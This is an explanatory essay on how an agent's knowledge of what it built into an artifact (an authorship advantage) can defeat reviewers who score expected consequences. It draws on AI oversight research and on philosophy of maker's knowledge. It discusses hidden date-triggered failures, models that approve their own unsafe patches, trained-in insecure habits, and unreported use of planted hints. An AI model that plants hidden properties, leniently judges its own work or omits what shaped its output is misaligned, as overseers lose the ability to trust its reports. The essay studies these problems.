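# Consequences an agent engineers rather than forecasts

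## Forecasting a consequence and building it in

An agent can know what its action will lead to either because it models the world better than others do, or because it made the thing that produces the consequence and knows what it put there. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI systems on judgments about what an action will lead to, and those systems write code, plans and messages that people then have to judge.

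Suppose one agent studies pressure charts and says it will rain in three days, and another delivers a payroll program that it wrote to stop working on 31 March and run normally on every other date. Each knows something about the future that the person receiving its work does not. The forecaster knows it from reading the atmosphere better. The programmer may know nothing about the atmosphere or who will be using the computer that day, but it knows the program will stop because it wrote the code that stops it.

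In one real case, David Tinley, a contractor, put code into programs he designed for Siemens so that they would malfunction after a certain date. He was sentenced to six months in prison, according to *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2019). Citing court documents, Schneier reports in *Insider Logic Bombs* that the programs were spreadsheets with scripts that Siemens used to manage equipment orders. They worked for years, then began to fail around 2014, and Siemens called Tinley each time they crashed. Siemens had the files all along but did not know why they failed, and even a perfect forecast of its equipment orders would not have helped it find out.

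### The reviewer and the score

The *reviewer* is the person or AI system that judges an action or a product by its expected consequences (some authors write "overseer" or "rater"). When an AI system proposes an action, the reviewer estimates how well things will go if the action goes ahead, and turns the estimate into a score. Developers can use the score for training, which shifts the system towards actions that score well, or for approval, in which case the action goes ahead only if the score is good enough. Reviewers use expected consequences because the real ones often come too late to learn from, or do damage in the meantime.

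*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind that rewards each step an agent takes with the sum of the immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how far the step improves future prospects. The estimate cannot use the observed outcome. Farquhar and colleagues worry that an agent which learns from outcomes over many steps will find strategies that no human understands, some of which earn reward without doing what anyone wanted. Under their method the agent has no incentive to set up such a strategy, since later rewards do not count towards the current step. But the agent's foresight is then largely the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does nothing about a bad action that scores well in a single step, and delivering a complete program set to act on a later date is a single step.

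*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design for a guardrail that approves or withholds a system's actions. A predictor estimates the probability of specified harms if the system acts and if it abstains. The system withholds the action when the difference between the two, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm), exceeds a threshold. Smaller versions of the same idea already run inside working agents. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes one such agent, WMA, which predicts the result of each candidate action and chooses among the actions by judging those results. The paper also covers methods that use predicted consequences in training.

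Suppose now that the agent knows something the reviewer does not. Write $U$ for how good the real consequences are, $x$ for everything the reviewer can see, and $h$ for a fact it cannot see. The best score the reviewer can give is an average over the possibilities:

$$E[U \mid x] = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,E[U \mid x, h]$$

Suppose a payroll program is worth 10 if it is sound and −1,000 if it stops on 31 March, and the reviewer thinks one program in a thousand contains such a date. The score is then 8.99. The programmer knows $h$, and so knows whether the right figure is 10 or −1,000. Both versions of the program get 8.99, so training on the score does not favor the sound one, and an approval threshold either passes both or rejects both. Better statistics on how often programmers do this would change the score slightly, but both versions would still get the same score.

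Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition under which scoring works. The score must be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent, meaning roughly that the agent cannot predict where the score will be wrong. An agent that pursues the score then also pursues what the reviewer wants. The score can fail to meet this condition even when the reviewer is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have thoughts while producing its output that the reviewer never has. Paul Christiano calls this difficulty the informed oversight problem.

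Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured some of this harm in *RLHS*, using shopping chatbots trained in two ways. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, when the rater could only guess how the purchase would turn out. The other learned from ratings given after a simulation had shown the rater some of the outcome. The chatbots could see a table of product features that the buyer could not. In a study with 200 human participants, immediate satisfaction was similar, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on guesses and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively. The actual value to the buyer was −0.16 and 0.43 respectively, on a scale where −1 is a product that fails the requirement and 1 is the cheapest one that meets it. These were small models giving pre-written answers in an artificial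 shop, so the exact sizes probably do not carry over to other settings. The direction is what one would expect from the formula, because training on guesses rewarded whatever raised the rater's guess.

### Two advantages

The shopping chatbot and the payroll programmer both have more information than their reviewer, and the numbers above would look the same for either. Distinguishing them requires a few terms.

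An *artifact* is anything an agent makes and hands over, such as code, a plan, a contract, a trained model or a message. A *hidden property* is a fact about an artifact that affects its consequences and is hard to discover by inspection. A date plainly visible on the first page of the payroll program is not hidden, and a reviewer who missed it was careless. The *design record* is what the author drew on while making the artifact, which covers its sources, intermediate steps, rejected options and intended effects. Some of it may be in files and some only in the author's memory.

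An agent has a *forecasting advantage* when it knows consequences better because it has a better model of the world, more data or more computation. It has an *authorship advantage* when it knows them better because it made the artifact and knows properties built into it.

Writing on AI oversight discusses forecasting advantages at length. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot observe, and lists reasons the system might know more than they do. It might have observations they lack, as Johann Galle did in September 1846 when he saw Neptune through a telescope and other astronomers had only inferred its existence. It might have a better model of the same observations, like a drone that works out the shape of a room from laser readings that its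 operator can see but cannot interpret. A footnote adds that it might have more computing power. These are all forecasting advantages, and the paper does not list authorship as another source of knowledge. Its closest example is an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct, but the agent does this by examining the code, and the example does not depend on its having written any of it.

Bengio and colleagues draw a different distinction, between predicting the consequences of actions and choosing outputs in order to influence those consequences. Their distinction concerns the purpose of an output, while the one here concerns where the knowledge comes from. A programmer who makes a trial version expire after thirty days has an authorship advantage over a customer who never read the terms, even if the programmer has no wish to influence the customer. Bengio and colleagues also measure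 safety against what the available data allow a predictor to anticipate, and they leave harms from missing data out of scope, so a perfectly honest guardrail could approve the payroll program and still meet their standard.

A maker can know what it put into a product without knowing how the product will fare, which often depends on the rest of the world. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each AI model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on test cases it had not seen. Every model overestimated its score on average, by 13 to 40 points, even though it had something close to a full design record.

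### Two tests

Two thought experiments tell the advantages apart.

In the world-model test, the reviewer receives the agent's model of the world, the observations behind it, and as much computing power as the agent has. If the agent still knows more about the consequence than the reviewer does, the difference comes from authorship. In the design-record test, the reviewer receives the design record, and any gap in knowledge that the record closes was due to authorship.

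In the first test, the world model must exclude the agent's memory of making the artifact. Otherwise the reviewer would learn the secret from it, and every gap would close. The reviewer's computing power must also match the agent's, because a reviewer with unlimited computation could try the program on every possible date. The design record causes a different problem because it lists sources, which can be facts about the world. A reviewer given a forecaster's notes also gets the pressure readings, so the gap closes and the forecast is wrongly classed as authorship. The remedy is to run the world-model test first and use the design record only to account for whatever gap remains.

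A reviewer with the same charts, model and computer would forecast the same rain without the design record, because the agent did not make the weather. With the payroll program, the reviewer could know everything the programmer knows about payrolls, employers and the calendar and still have no reason to single out 31 March without the one line of the design record that explains the date.

Most real cases combine forecasting and engineering. For example, someone who knows the market writes a sales letter and expects four readers in a hundred to order. A reviewer with the same knowledge would expect the same. The author also knows that the product lacks a feature the letter seems to promise. This is a fact about the product, like those the shopping chatbot could look up in its table, and a reviewer with the same table would catch the discrepancy. But the author also set up the order form so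 that a short code on the reply card enrols the customer in a monthly plan. A reviewer could not work out what the code does from knowledge of the market, because the author decided it.

The wording of the letter is harder to classify. The author tried thirty openings and kept one because readers tend to mistake it for an offer of a free trial. A reviewer with the same understanding of readers and the same computing power could predict this if it thought to ask and was willing to repeat the search. With the design record, it would not need to. It seems fairest to call this a forecasting advantage that authorship makes easier to use.

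| What the agent knows | Reviewer gets the world model and computing power | Reviewer then gets the design record | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain in three days | Gap closes | Nothing left to close | Forecasting |
| The program stops on 31 March | Gap remains | Gap closes | Authorship |
| Four readers in a hundred will order | Gap closes | Nothing left to close | Forecasting |
| The reply code starts a monthly plan | Gap remains | Gap closes | Authorship |
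| Readers will misread the opening line | Gap closes after a long search | Search becomes unnecessary | Mostly forecasting |

The world-model test can only be a thought experiment for human agents, because nobody can copy one person's understanding of the world into another. AI systems allow a closer approximation, because a fresh copy of the same model has the author's world model and computing power but no memory of making the artifact. The match is still imperfect, since the copy can also infer the author's choices from what it would have done itself, and may guess correctly where a stranger would not.

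*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment roughly like this. Researchers trained an "observer" to answer questions about an AI assistant's behavior, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task or claimed to have run code that it never ran. The observer shares the assistant's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) and can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's answer. It averaged an AUROC of 0.907. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random case of misbehavior above a random innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. Their extra size and equal data did not make up for being outside, which is what we would expect if there were an authorship advantage.

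The result is weaker than those figures suggest. Another outside model, which had no such training and only read the transcript, scored 0.828, so some of the shortfall of the two trained outsiders may come from how they responded to the training. When the methods included reasoning before the answer, the observer did about as well as an outside monitor. Sharing weights also gives the observer both the world model and something like a design record, whereas the tests require the two to be separate.

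The design-record test also assumes that the record is complete and true. Friedl and colleagues prove that asking the author, the obvious source, doesn't guarantee such a record. If a training method depends only on behavior and doesn't favor any agent over an equally capable one, it may produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would believe, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, as long as it would make them in some situations outside training.

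In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so forecasts fail after a finite time. After that, the forecaster no longer has an advantage over its reviewer, but the payroll program still contains the date 31 March. This raises the question of whether an advantage from authorship can outlast one from forecasting.

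## What a maker knows about the thing it made

The advantage of having made something can outlast an advantage from forecasting only if makers know what they have made. The payroll programmer seems to know that the program will stop on 31 March, but has never watched it stop and has no statistics on similar programs. Philosophers have long argued that making a thing gives the maker a special kind of knowledge of it, and their argument is good for some facts about the thing but poor for others.

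### Intention and prediction

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. Most people sense the difference at once, but Anscombe thinks it still needs explaining. She counts both remarks as predictions in a broad sense, since both can turn out false, and finds the difference in how the speaker would justify them. Someone who expects to be sick can point to evidence, such as nausea. Someone who is going for a walk gives a reason for walking, perhaps that the office is stuffy, and would be puzzled if asked for evidence that the walk will happen.

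A person can intend something and still predict that it won't happen. A programmer may intend a payroll program to run every month but predict, from a record of past mistakes, that it will fail one month.

Anscombe also imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective has to correct the list. If the shopper's list does not match, he has bought the wrong thing, and changing the list would not help. A program's specification is like the shopper's list, and a reviewer's description of the program is like the detective's.

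Anscombe calls people's knowledge of their own intentional actions *practical knowledge*, and she borrows from Thomas Aquinas the idea that it is "the cause of what it understands". In *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell says she knows that the pangolin is endangered because it is endangered, so her knowledge depends on the fact. But when she drinks her coffee intentionally, what she is doing depends on her knowledge, because she would not be drinking it intentionally if she did not know she was drinking it. Campbell takes "cause" here to mean formal cause, or what makes an event the kind of event it is. *Practical Knowledge*, a commentary on the same part of Anscombe's book, argues that Anscombe also meant cause in the everyday sense of bringing something about. Both senses fit the payroll program. The programmer's plan makes the stop on 31 March a designed stop rather than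 a crash, and it is also why the programmer typed the line.

Anscombe's main example is close to authorship. A man directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports on it. She admits that his imagination would have to be superhuman, because he has to settle every point in the right order, while someone merely wondering how to build a house can leave many open. If all goes well, the director can say what the building is like, which other people learn by looking at it.

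The obvious objection is that he knows only what the house is like *if* the workers obeyed him. Anscombe replies with a simpler case: she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She thinks she can say what she is writing without adding "if my intention is getting executed". Özaltun's *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (2016) defends this reply. If the chalk fails and no words appear, there is nothing on the board for Anscombe to know, but her mistake is in the writing rather than in her judgment of any evidence. When the chalk works, she knows what is on the board and not just what she meant to put there. Özaltun lists several philosophers who find this too strong and limit the agent's special knowledge to her intention or her attempt.

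### The maker's-knowledge tradition

Thomas Hobbes had used a similar idea three centuries earlier to decide which subjects could be sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes' Philosophy of Science* explains that he thought science requires knowledge of actual causes, which only a maker has, from attending to the thing while constructing it. Geometry qualifies because people draw the lines and figures they reason about, and civil philosophy, his term for the theory of the state, qualifies because people make the commonwealth. Since people did not make natural bodies, physics does not qualify, and a physicist has to work backward from effects and can learn only what the causes may be. Gauthier's *Hobbes on Demonstration and Construction* quotes Hobbes as writing that the maker in a demonstrable subject "does no more but deduce the consequences of his own operation".

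Giambattista Vico, who taught rhetoric in Naples in the early eighteenth century, turned the idea into the general principle that "the true is precisely what is made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*, he used it against René Descartes, who had treated clear and distinct ideas as the source of truth. Vico objected that the mind does not make itself, so it cannot learn how it is made by knowing itself. He later applied the principle to history. People made their laws, languages and customs, so people can understand them by tracing how they came about. But Vico also thought that Providence guided nations through the same series of stages, so the people who made these institutions were contributing to an order they had not planned.

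Neither Hobbes nor Vico says exactly how a maker's knowledge differs from that of someone who looks carefully at the finished thing. Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, takes up this question with a chess game. Alice moves her king's pawn two squares, Bob watches her, and Carol, in another room, hears about the move from Bob. All three now have the same information, but each can give a different account of it. Bob can say that he saw the pawn move, while Alice can say that she moved it, even in a correspondence game where she never sees Bob's board. In Floridi's other example, Alice knows that Bob's coffee is sweet because she put two spoons of sugar in it, while Bob has to taste it or ask her.

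If the information is the same, as Floridi concludes, then a maker knows nothing about the product that a reviewer could not also know. Alice's advantage over Bob lasts only until his first sip, so the sugar is hardly a hidden property. Maker's knowledge gives the author an advantage only when the other person has no easy way to test the product. For the payroll program, the test would be to run it with the clock set to 31 March, which is easy for someone who knows the date and hard for someone who must try every date and every other condition that might stop a program.

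### Failed intentions and unforeseen effects

Floridi assumes that Alice succeeds because he wants to analyze her knowledge, and she would have none if she had picked up the salt. Real makers cannot assume this. The most influential objection to Anscombe, as Özaltun reports, is Donald Davidson's claim that a person can do something intentionally without believing that she is succeeding. In Davidson's example, someone presses hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies. She may well be making all ten intentionally, but she will not know until she looks at the bottom sheet.

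The objection does less damage to the idea of an authorship advantage than to Anscombe's thesis. Suppose the payroll programmer tends to get such things wrong, so that one time in ten the date check does not work and the program runs normally. With the values used earlier (10 for a program that keeps running and −1,000 for one that stops), the programmer should expect

$$0.9 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.1 \times 10 = -899$$

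The reviewer's estimate is still 8.99. The programmer is far from certain but still knows much more than the reviewer. It makes little difference here whether the programmer knows the outcome directly, as Anscombe holds, or knows only the intention and infers the rest from past success. On the second view, a reviewer with the design record could make the same inference, as we would expect from the design-record test.

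A more serious limit is that people know their actions under some descriptions and not others. In Anscombe's best-known case, a man is pumping poisoned water into a house's supply. He could answer the questions in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy by saying that he is moving his arm because he is pumping, and pumping because he wants to refill the tank. If he doesn't know the water is poisoned, he knows that he is refilling the tank but not that he is poisoning the people in the house, although he is doing both with the same movement of his arm. Campbell's coffee drinker, who drinks on purpose and spills coffee over the side by accident, is a milder case.

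The sociologist Robert Merton listed reasons for such surprises in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People may know too little, or make errors, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want one result so much that they don't consider others, or hold a value that requires the action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction can also change the behavior it describes. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer, which encouraged workers to organize and so slowed the process. These reasons count against Hobbes's confidence about the commonwealth. Legislators know what they wrote into a law, but its effects depend on how millions of people respond, and an economist who had no part in the drafting may predict those effects better.

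Even in geometry, where nothing outside a construction can interfere with it, the maker can miss what follows from it. Hobbes tried many times to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. He had made the circle in the sense his theory requires, but that did not help him see that the task could not be done. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible in 1882.

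### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a precise version of this limit for computer programs in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it was written, and that some programs have and others lack. One example is giving an error message for at least one input. For any such property, no procedure can always tell correctly whether a given program has it.

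The proof uses Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Call the property $P$, and suppose that a procedure $D$ could decide it. Suppose also that a program which never finishes on any input lacks $P$. (If it has $P$, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let $Q$ be some program that does have $P$. To find out whether a program $M$ finishes on an input $w$, write a new program $N$ with two steps:

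1. Run $M$ on $w$ and throw away the result.
2. Run $Q$ on whatever input $N$ received.

If $M$ finishes on $w$, then $N$ does exactly what $Q$ does, so it has $P$. If $M$ never finishes, $N$ never reaches the second step, so it lacks $P$. Applying $D$ to $N$ would therefore reveal whether $M$ finishes on $w$. Since no procedure can do that for every $M$ and $w$, $D$ cannot exist.

The author of $N$ knows what both steps are for but is in no better position than anyone else to know whether the second will ever run. In 1960, for instance, a programmer could have written a few lines that search for positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n$ greater than 2, and stop on finding them. The programmer would have understood every line without knowing whether the program would ever stop. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that it never will. Anyone who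 had heard of the proof then knew this as well as the programmer did.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for determining the behavior of all programs, but a programmer needs to understand only the one they chose to write. The payroll programmer starts from the behavior and writes code to produce it, keeping the rest simple enough that the date check is sure to run. A programmer can even write a proof that the code behaves as intended while writing the code. The theorem also does not show that a reviewer must miss the date, because many individual programs are easy to check. Strictly, it applies only to idealized machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so an exhaustive search could in principle answer every such question, but for most programs it would take far too long.

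### What authorship gives

A maker knows, from having made a thing, the properties it built in on purpose, the design record, and the intended use. It does not thereby know everything that follows from the design.

A maker's knowledge of a thing's intended use is the most secure, because the maker decides that use. Anscombe gives the example of saying "It's yours!" to someone who admires a thing she owns, which makes it true. An author who decides that a program is for small firms does much the same, but may still not know who will use it. Knowledge of the design record depends on the author's memory and notes. Knowledge of built-in properties also depends on the author having carried out the plan correctly, so the author is most likely to be wrong about these, though testing can make the knowledge more secure.

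Consequences require more than any of these. Write $P$ for a property of the artifact, $W$ for the circumstances it ends up in, and $C$ for a consequence:

$$P \text{ and } W \;\Rightarrow\; C$$

The author knows $P$ from having written it. Knowing $W$ takes a model of the world, and working out that $C$ follows takes reasoning or computation. A reviewer may be better at both. The payroll programmer can be so confident of the consequence because $W$ requires only that someone run the program and that the computer's clock reach 31 March. A law meant to raise wages depends on much more, and its author should be correspondingly less confident.

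### Four cases

A locksmith who cuts a key and sets a lock to match it knows before trying the key that it will open the lock. If the lock has five pins with ten possible heights each, someone who has only the lock faces 100,000 possible keys. The right key's shape is then a hidden property, which the locksmith's note of the five heights would reveal at once. The locksmith may still not know whether someone could open the lock without the key. From 1790 Joseph Bramah's firm displayed a lock in its London window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. In 1851 a visiting American locksmith, Alfred Charles Hobbs, picked it after about 51 hours of work over 16 days. The weakness was in Bramah's own design, but he evidently did not know of it when he offered the prize.

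An accidental bug can have the same effect as the payroll programmer's date check. On 31 December 2008, many of Microsoft's Zune music players froze because the clock code entered an endless loop on the last day of a leap year. Nobody had chosen that date. The people who wrote the code had no authorship advantage, and a reviewer who tried day 366 would have found the failure before they did. The design record would not have mentioned the date, but it would have shown that the programmers meant the loop to finish on every day of the year, and a reviewer could have checked the code against that. Authors may even judge their work less accurately than outsiders if they are overconfident, as the AI models in OWE-Bench were about their scores.

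Novelists know which clues they planted and what they meant by them, but not everything that readers will find. In the foreword to the second edition of *The Lord of the Rings*, J. R. R. Tolkien denied that he had written an allegory of the Second World War, and he distinguished allegory, which the author intends, from applicability, which he left to the reader. Tolkien was the best authority on what he had intended. But writing the book gave him no special knowledge of whether readers would go on connecting the ring with the atomic bomb, and a publisher who followed the reviews might have known better.

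Neural networks are the hardest case for the idea that makers know what they make. Trainers write the training procedure, choose the data and define the score, and they know what they want the network for. But the procedure sets the weights, often billions of them, and no person decides what any one weight should be. Unlike Anscombe's director, who had to settle every point of the building, trainers leave nearly every point of the network open. When they want to know why the network gave some answer, they have to work backward from effects to possible causes, like Hobbes's physicist. Floridi's earlier paper *A defence of constructionism* (2011) holds that agents know something when they can build it and can fit what they learn into an account of it. Trainers can build networks, but they mostly lack such an account of them.

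The people who train a network can still have an authorship advantage over particular properties. If they deliberately train it to answer in French whenever a prompt contains a certain rare word, they know to test that word, and a stranger with the same weights does not. They should still run the test, because training carries out an intention less reliably than writing code does. The network did not choose its weights either, so Vico's objection to Descartes applies to it too. But it does produce its own answers, and experiments on language models have begun to measure how much a model knows about what it put into its answers.

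## Whether language models know what they put into their own output

Suppose a language model, instead of a human programmer, writes the payroll program that stops on 31 March. The model has an authorship advantage only if it knows about the date and keeps that knowledge until it matters. Even then, it may not tell a reviewer about the date. Studies of self-knowledge in language models tend to mix up knowing, retaining and reporting. Some measure what a model knows while writing, some what a later instance of it can recover, and some what it will report. A good result on one of these may not carry over to the others.

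A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which depend only on its weights and the text so far. Later steps in the same conversation can use earlier activations. A fresh instance has none of them, but it will compute much the same activations again if someone gives it the whole text, including any private reasoning. So a model that reasoned in writing about why to pick 31 March can recover the reason without any insight into its own workings, as long as someone keeps the transcript.

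Sometimes a model's output refers to a choice that was never made, so there is nothing to recover. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.1, as host, said it was thinking of a five-letter word and told the player that the word contained no A. When the player asked it to be completely honest, it answered that it had never stored a word and that the earlier claim was role-play. That answer is only another self-report, but it is plausible because nothing in the conversation specified a word.

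### Intended words and inserted words

The experiment closest to the question of authorship comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Instead of letting them answer, he wrote a random word, such as "bread", into their replies and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

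A model could judge whether it chose the word "bread" by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by checking the activations it computed before the word appeared, where a planned answer would show up. To distinguish these, Lindsey recorded the activation pattern associated with "bread" and added it while the model was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then became more likely to accept "bread" as its own choice, and it made up reasons for having chosen it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what it had been about to say, which is some evidence that it has this knowledge while writing. It also means that someone who can edit the activations can get the model to claim a word it never chose.

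In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for aquariums appeared in the activations although the sentence did not mention them. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the final layer, which determines the next word, so a reviewer reading the copied sentence would have found no sign of it.

It is much less clear that models can report what is in their activations. Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into them, then added the pattern for one of 50 words to their activations. Under the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so it was not just answering yes. Still, Lindsey writes that failures "remain the norm".

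Replications with openly available models have found a similar but weaker effect. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), these models can detect that something is wrong, but they often make up the concept they name. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the effect as highly sensitive to the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after its controls. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 75.2% of the time without a background document and 37.9% of the time with one that explained introspection, but the document helped another model.

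Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept and nobody changed its activations. Four open models often labeled these as injections too, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect something unusual, whatever its source. That may be enough for a model to deny writing a word that someone else inserted into its output, but it would not be enough to tell a reviewer what the model put into a program on purpose.

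### Predicting and describing itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model knows its own behavior better than an outsider with the same evidence. They trained models to answer questions about what they would do, such as whether their next number in a sequence would be even or what the second letter of their answer would be. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own answers, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of facts about Llama's answers. On tasks that neither had trained on, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%.

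Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions of its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorized facts about itself.

The advantage disappeared on longer outputs. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer at predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review, or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its next word internally and reads the answer off that, which cannot be done for a whole story. These results do not show that models forget what they have written, because the models were predicting text they had not yet written. But programs and plans are long, so a model's ability to predict the second letter of its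 output is weak evidence that it can predict them. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" It scored 74.5%, while GPT-4o scored 76.5% at predicting Llama.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model may predict its own output better than a different model can because it resembles itself more, without any introspection. A nearly identical model would make a fairer comparison. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of one model that differed only in their random starting point.

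They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure is the difference in the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences,

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, comes from asking the model which sentence is better. If model $A$ can introspect, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should track its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ more closely than it tracks the $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ of a very similar model, but it did not. One model's answers tended to match another's probabilities better the more alike the two models were, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. Both methods picked the grammatical sentence well above chance, but they agreed only weakly on individual items.

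A model does not choose how probable a sentence is the way a programmer chooses a date, so a failure here is weak evidence about whether it knows its own intentions. The objection matters more for interpreting the earlier result. If a twin predicts Llama as well as Llama does, the advantage Binder and colleagues measured came from being the same kind of model, and it would count as a forecasting advantage under the world-model test. Lindsey interprets the two studies in much the same way. He thinks models predict themselves better because they can use their own learned abstractions, and that neither study shows a model observing its own processing.

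Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways without describing the behavior to them, then asked the models about it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. After training that changed all layers, a model that had learned to take risky gambles described itself as risk-seeking in every response. One that had learned to write insecure code acknowledged this in 82% of responses. In the third experiment, models had learned to steer a conversation until the other person said a particular word. They identified the word in 72% of responses when it was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

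The model does know something about its output, including what the message was for in the conversation game, but this is knowledge of a habit. Bozoukov and colleagues could produce nearly the same answers by adding a list of numbers to an untrained model's activations, using the same list whatever the model was writing. A model in that state can report that its code tends to be insecure, but it would have to look at a particular program to identify where. Because training put the habit in the weights, every fresh copy of the model also knows about it, including a copy that a reviewer uses.

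### Errors in its own work

Later recovery is easier to test with mistakes, because a researcher can check whether the model finds them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, leaving everything else the same. He defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

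A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in user messages and 28% of those in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

The models evidently could have fixed these errors but did not. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, since most ordinary training sets contain almost no examples of writers correcting themselves, while sets made from the output of reasoning models contain many.

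Tsui had written the errors into the replies himself, though, so the models had not made them. He says that his result concerns the role a text has in the conversation and leaves the question of authorship open. But when he took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Most of the rest may be errors that the models could not recognize anywhere, as with other accidental bugs.

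*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how 10 models judged their own work in the conversation that produced it and in a fresh one, on tasks such as fixing software and handling email. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when it rated the code in the same response that produced it, and to 0.92 when it did so one turn later. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's code even when the conversation presented the code as Claude's own, so the layout of the conversation does not explain the drop. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Allowing a model more reasoning did not reliably help.

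In this case the author does worse than a fresh copy of itself that has only the artifact. A reviewer can check whether the code passes its tests, and being the author seems only to have made the model lenient. Another part of the study comes closer to testing knowledge of a property the model built in. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the software with instructions to write unsafe code, and kept the cases where the model did so. The model had therefore read the reason for the flaw when it wrote the patch. In one setting it was still five times as likely to approve the patch when the patch was presented as its own previous work. A model can have much of the design record while writing and still give a worse account of the result than a reviewer who didn't write it. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and they do not know how large the effect would be over a long working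 session.

### What a model will report

A model may give a wrong account of its output because it does not know what shaped the output or because it does not report what it knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged self-access mixed. It describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

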